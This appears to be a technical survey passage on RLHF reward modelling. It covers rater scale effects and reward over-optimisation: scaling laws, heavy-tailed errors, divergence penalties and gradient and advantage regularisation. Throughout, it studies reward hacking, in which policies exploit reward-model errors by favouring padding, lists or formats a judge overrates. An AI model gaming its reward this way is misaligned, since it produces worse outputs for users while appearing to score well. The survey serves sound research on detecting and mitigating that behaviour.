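*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses vote shares to train an ensemble of reward models that represents disagreement between people. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of its members that prefer each response equals the share of annotators who do. The method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the errors in vote share left by the earlier ones.

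On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward model could achieve by fully favouring one response in each pair. This is a weak baseline. For a pair with majority share q, a perfect majority predictor has a squared error of (1 − q)², which is 0.75 − q higher than the (q − ½)² error from predicting an even split. The average majority share was 63 per cent on one dataset and 74 per cent on another, so predicting an even split every time would also beat the baseline on those two. An ensemble can do this by giving equal weight to any reward model and its negative. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares would have been a more informative comparison, because it can predict intermediate probabilities.

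Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so a calibrated ensemble need not resemble any real groups of people. They also show how to remove ensemble members that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration.

### Raters who use the scale differently

A simple model of rater j is

y = aⱼ + bⱼ r + noise,

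where aⱼ is the rater's generosity and bⱼ is how widely the rater spreads the scores. When one person compares two responses, aⱼ cancels. A binary choice also removes most of the effect of bⱼ, although a larger bⱼ relative to the noise still makes choices more consistent. A strength label keeps bⱼ and a rating keeps both, so the extra information about gaps comes mixed with information about the rater.

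Wilde and colleagues estimate each person's slider scale along with the reward, which corrects for bⱼ if the person answers enough questions. Pooled preference datasets usually have no such correction. In the HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues found that the subsets from one annotation company had peaks near "better" in both directions, while the subset from another peaked near "equal". They suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier. They used the scaled loss, which counts a pair labelled "better" twice as much as one labelled "slightly better". If the difference comes from the companies' habits, this loss gives one company's annotators more weight for no good reason.

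Reported agreement on preference strength can also overstate how reliable the raters are. In the HelpSteer2 data, agreement was 0.489 for the raw labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the team filtered the labels much as it later did for HelpSteer3, and to 0.878 after it dropped ties. Keeping the labels that agree most raises measured agreement even if no rater has become more reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" labels so inconsistent when repeated that it tested its models only on pairs labelled "much better".

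One cautious approach is to compare preference strengths only within similar groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with signals such as response time, where a quick answer suggests a strong preference. It groups comparisons by annotator and text length before using response times, so that a slow reader's answers do not all look like weak preferences. The recorded times included time spent writing justifications, which probably blurred the signal.

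If most raters share a preference for length, graded labels will measure it more precisely than choices do, and the reward model will learn it faster.

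## Does a better-regularised reward model give a better policy?

Researchers have mostly tested these penalties on comparisons between responses fixed in advance. A policy produces new responses that the reward model scores highly, so a penalty can improve held-out accuracy and still leave the policy no better. Checking whether the policy improves requires measuring true quality at every stage of optimisation, and asking people to judge that many responses would be very expensive.

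### The founding measurement

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a reward model in place of people. They used this gold model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

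They measure the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d).

A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The best-of-N peak is at d = a/2b, with a height of a²/4b. The reinforcement-learning peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. If optimisation continues, the gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-N, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

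Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so the improvement came from a lower b. If a/b starts at 3, lowering b by just 10 per cent raises the peak by 26 per cent and nearly doubles the divergence at which it occurs.

More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one did not improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

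Reward models with equal held-out loss seemed about equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, though Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak. If the pattern extends to complexity penalties on the reward model, a penalty that lowers held-out loss should also raise the gold-score curve. The experiments varied size, data and the KL penalty but not the reward model's regularisation, so they did not test this. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, so there were no annotator mistakes for a penalty to guard against.

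The decline must come from something other than random noise in the scores, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, an extra point of score would bring on average V/(V + W) points of quality, where V and W are the variances of quality and noise. If the noise had half the variance of quality, that would be two thirds of a point. The fraction is always positive, so true quality would never fall as the score rose.

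### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for a line in M.

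The exact form is less certain. A line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than √ln M for the same reward model when noise had changed a third of the labels. With either form, the returns diminish sharply. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 40 per cent, and doubling the data again adds less than 3 per cent. The rule also implies that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence.

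The theory behind the rule treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so comparisons carry no information about responses outside the dataset. But the reward models in these experiments had to score unseen responses, as real reward models do, so a good fit doesn't confirm the theory's mechanism.

One step in the proof gives a good theoretical reason to regularise. If each score is the posterior mean, which is the response's expected true quality given the comparisons, then expected true quality equals expected score for any policy chosen using those comparisons. Raising the score then can't lower quality on average, and over-optimisation disappears. A penalty that moves scores towards the posterior mean should therefore help the policy, but this argument requires the right prior and the right model of how annotators choose.

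The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

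### When a penalty only changes the KL weight

If a penalty on the reward model multiplies every score by c, the policy's KL-penalised objective becomes

E[c r] − β KL = c (E[r] − (β/c) KL).

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying every score by c is the same as dividing the KL weight by c. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to set the weight to 1 throughout its proofs.

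Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses with true qualities of 2, 1 and −1, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the best policies are:

| Scores used | Good response | Fair response | Flawed response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2, 1 and 3 | 24% | 9% | 67% | −0.09 |
| All halved | 31% | 19% | 51% | 0.29 |
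| Flawed response lowered to 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 1.15 |

Halving the scores or doubling β reduces the damage, but no amount of uniform shrinkage raises this policy above its initial 0.67, whereas correcting the one mistaken score does.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Shrinking all rewards uniformly is equivalent to raising β, so it should offer no more than early stopping. A fair test of a reward-model penalty requires retuning β for each reward model or comparing policies at equal divergence. Ensembles and the batch-wise penalty changed how responses ranked, which retuning β cannot do.

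### Low average error and a bad policy

Optimisation favours the responses a reward model overrates, so even a model with a very low average error can produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*. They show that, for any average error above zero, some realistic distribution of training data allows high regret, meaning the policy's true reward falls far short of the best achievable.

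Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of response by 10 points and scores all others correctly. If that kind makes up 0.01 per cent of the training data, the model's average error is only 0.001. If every response is really worth 0 and the starting policy matches the training data, the best policy at β = 1 produces the overrated kind 69 per cent of the time. At β = 2, that share falls to 1.5 per cent, but the policy also responds less to real differences in quality.

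A low enough average error guarantees a good policy if the data cover every possible response. If each response makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε limits the error on any single response to ε/p and the regret from maximising the score to 2ε/p. This guarantee has almost no practical value for text, because a particular 100-token answer might have a probability of e^(−100), and the average error would have to be similarly tiny for the bound to be useful.

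The argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a reward model, or that a policy would find its errors. Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy, so that the data cover its current responses, or subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, who showed for linear rewards that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. That result also requires the data to cover the relevant responses.

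Li and colleagues prove a more reassuring bound for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. With n training prompts, the policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is at most of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts halve the bound. Their main assumption is feature coverage, meaning that as prompts accumulate, the part of any response's features outside the directions already covered shrinks towards zero. Training by stochastic gradient ascent over T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/8) to the bound, and halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

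However, the proof assumes that training uses the true rewards. It bounds the harm from having too few prompts but does not cover errors in the reward model, which concern Fluri and co-authors. In the earlier example of correctness and length, the proof would assume that the right weight on each cue is already known.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which a KL penalty fails at any strength. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, very large errors are rare but still common enough that some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with no more true quality than the starting policy.

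Suppose the probability of an error above x is e^(−√x). Suppose also that a policy matches the starting policy except in a small share of its answers, all of which have an error above x.

| Share of answers | Error in those answers | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 1,000 | just over 10 | 0.26 | 22 |
| 0.1% | over 10,000 | just over 10 | 0.09 | 86 |
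| 0.01% | over 100,000 | just over 10 | 0.03 | 298 |

The rise in score stays about the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so the rise can exceed the KL penalty at any KL weight. If the errors had a standard normal distribution, the divergence in the first row would be about 5,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same work, adds the condition that the error is independent of true quality.

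The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. A scalar head that follows a normalisation layer can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because its scores stay within a fixed range, such as −9 to 9 in an earlier example. Independence between error and quality is harder to satisfy. If a reward model overrates padded answers and padding makes them worse, the errors are largest where quality is lowest. Gold scores still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, so this dependence is more likely than heavy tails to have caused the declines seen so far.

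In reply to the heavy-tailed case, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is

ln Σ p²/q,

where p and q are a response's new and starting probabilities. Squaring p makes the divergence far more sensitive to responses that have become many times more likely. In the table it grows as the KL divergence shrinks, so a limit on it also limits how far the score can inflate. Zhang and colleagues prove such a limit for a family of tails that includes e^(−√x). They report that higher-order Rényi penalties also improved the agreement between proxy and gold rewards in experiments with artificially heavy tails.

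*Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that chi-squared divergence often outperformed KL divergence in five environments with a known true reward. Chi-squared divergence ranks policies in the same order as Rényi divergence of order 2. Both chi-squared and KL discourage a rare, excellent answer as strongly as a rare, overrated one.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A strong penalty on the reward model can also slow the policy's learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least of order

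v^(−1/3),

where v is the variance of the scores across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If everything the policy is likely to write gets a similar score, the gradient is tiny even when the ranking is perfect.

Suppose a policy gives each of two ordinary answers a probability of 49.5 per cent and an excellent answer a probability of 1 per cent. One reward model ranks all three correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another puts the two ordinary answers in the wrong order, at 0.51 and 0.50, but scores the excellent answer at 1.00. The second model orders only two of the three pairs correctly, but its scores have about 90 times the variance, so the lower limit on learning time is about 4.5 times lower.

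Razin and colleagues prove that a simplified policy, with a separate parameter for each response, can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an almost completely inaccurate one. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, also showed that accuracy alone isn't enough to produce a good policy. A proxy reward with higher variance sometimes led to better performance than the ground-truth reward.

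Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so shrinking scores tenfold raises the lower limit on learning time by a factor of 4.6. Developers can undo this by rescaling the scores, which Razin and colleagues describe as common practice. Rescaling doesn't help if a penalty removes distinctions among the responses the policy usually writes but keeps wide gaps elsewhere. An aggressive information bottleneck could do this if the training pairs mostly contrast good answers with terrible ones. The right penalty strength also depends on the policy, because the same reward model can produce high score variance for one policy and low variance for another.

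A policy that learns slowly can easily be mistaken for one that resists over-optimisation. When a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response, the policy trained on it changes less in a fixed number of steps and may not yet have reached its peak performance. Experiments that compare reward models should therefore train each policy past its peak, or at least compare policies at equal divergence from the initial policy.

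### Changing how the policy uses the scores

Several recent methods leave the reward model alone and restrain the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the squared size of the policy's gradient:

maximise J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average score and γ sets the strength. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score. They argue that exploitable errors tend to form sharp peaks, as when a judge gives a wrong answer high marks for one particular format. If two similar responses differ in score by far more than they could differ in quality, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. For example, suppose a tenth of the policy's response pairs have a score gap above 3 when the true gap is at most 0.5. The reward model's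 loss is then at least 0.02 nats per comparison above the minimum.

Ackermann and colleagues report that a gradient penalty gives a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Without the gradient penalty, true performance collapsed as the gradient grew, and the penalty prevented this.

Their proof assumes continuous responses and a normally distributed policy, and language models have neither. They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong, and a steady preference for longer answers could create one. The result is also in some tension with Razin and colleagues' result. Flatness is desirable where training ends, but a large γ could slow learning at the start, much as a low-variance reward does.

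Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at the sign of each response's advantage. The advantage A is the response's score minus the average score for a group of responses to the same prompt, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. The smallest change to the scalar head's weights that would flip the sign has size

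Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the response's hidden state and h̄ is the group's average. Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, so responses with fragile signs count for less.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their hidden states lie 5 and 50 away from the average, so their values of Δ are 0.1 and 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training makes the second response less likely although it scored above average. The method sets ε at a chosen quantile of Δ in each batch, so it reverses about the same share of updates in every batch. Multiplying every score by c scales Δ and ε equally and leaves the multipliers unchanged, so the method does more than adjust the KL weight.

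On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, Ono and colleagues' method had the highest win rate in most settings against four alternatives, including one that used an ensemble of reward models. The method accounts only for changes to the reward model's head and treats the features as fixed. If the reward model strongly and consistently favours lists, the signs of their advantages will be robust to those changes, and the policy will still learn to write lists.

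In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, a method for tuning how responses are selected without further training. It uses a sample of responses with known true rewards to find the best N for best-of-N. It can also tune a softer rule that chooses among N candidates with probability proportional to e^(kr), where r is the proxy's score and a smaller k relies less on that score. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for its top 5 per cent of scores. Tuning k gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. They also tested 44-million-parameter reward models trained on a gold model's labels. Tuning found the peak in true reward whenever there was one. The best choice was to ignore a reward model that was wrong throughout.

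HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true reward under best-of-N sampling has at most one peak or trough as N grows. The theorem as printed covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers are between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score or between the 99th and 99.5th. Best-of-N then selects a good answer 12 per cent of the time at N = 2, 5 per cent at N = 10, 24 per cent at N = 100 and 1 per cent at N = 1,000, so there are two peaks. There is only one peak if true reward rises up to some percentile and falls after it.

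Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) that DPO's built-in regularisation weakens as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the training responses. They weight each pair by how much more or less likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write both responses, and cap the weight. If each response has become half as likely, the pair counts a quarter as much. They report less over-optimisation than with ordinary DPO, especially when the KL weight is low.

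### Who judges the policy?

The main experiments on over-optimisation and its remedies measured true quality with a model or a known answer, not with human judgements of the resulting policies.

| Work | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter reward model |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | GPT-4's preferences |
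| Ackermann and colleagues | A GPT model's preferences; correct answers in mathematics |
| Ono and colleagues | Gold reward model |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Constructed reward; gold reward model trained on human preferences |

Using a larger reward model in place of human judges makes it practical to score the millions of responses needed to fit a curve. But, as in the ensemble experiments, the larger model's biases count as quality. The curves therefore show only how a small reward model departs from the larger one, whose own departure from human judgement would be additional.

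There is much less evidence from human evaluation. For example, the small expert test of the Bayesian non-negative reward model did not include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy in their experiments, so they list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.
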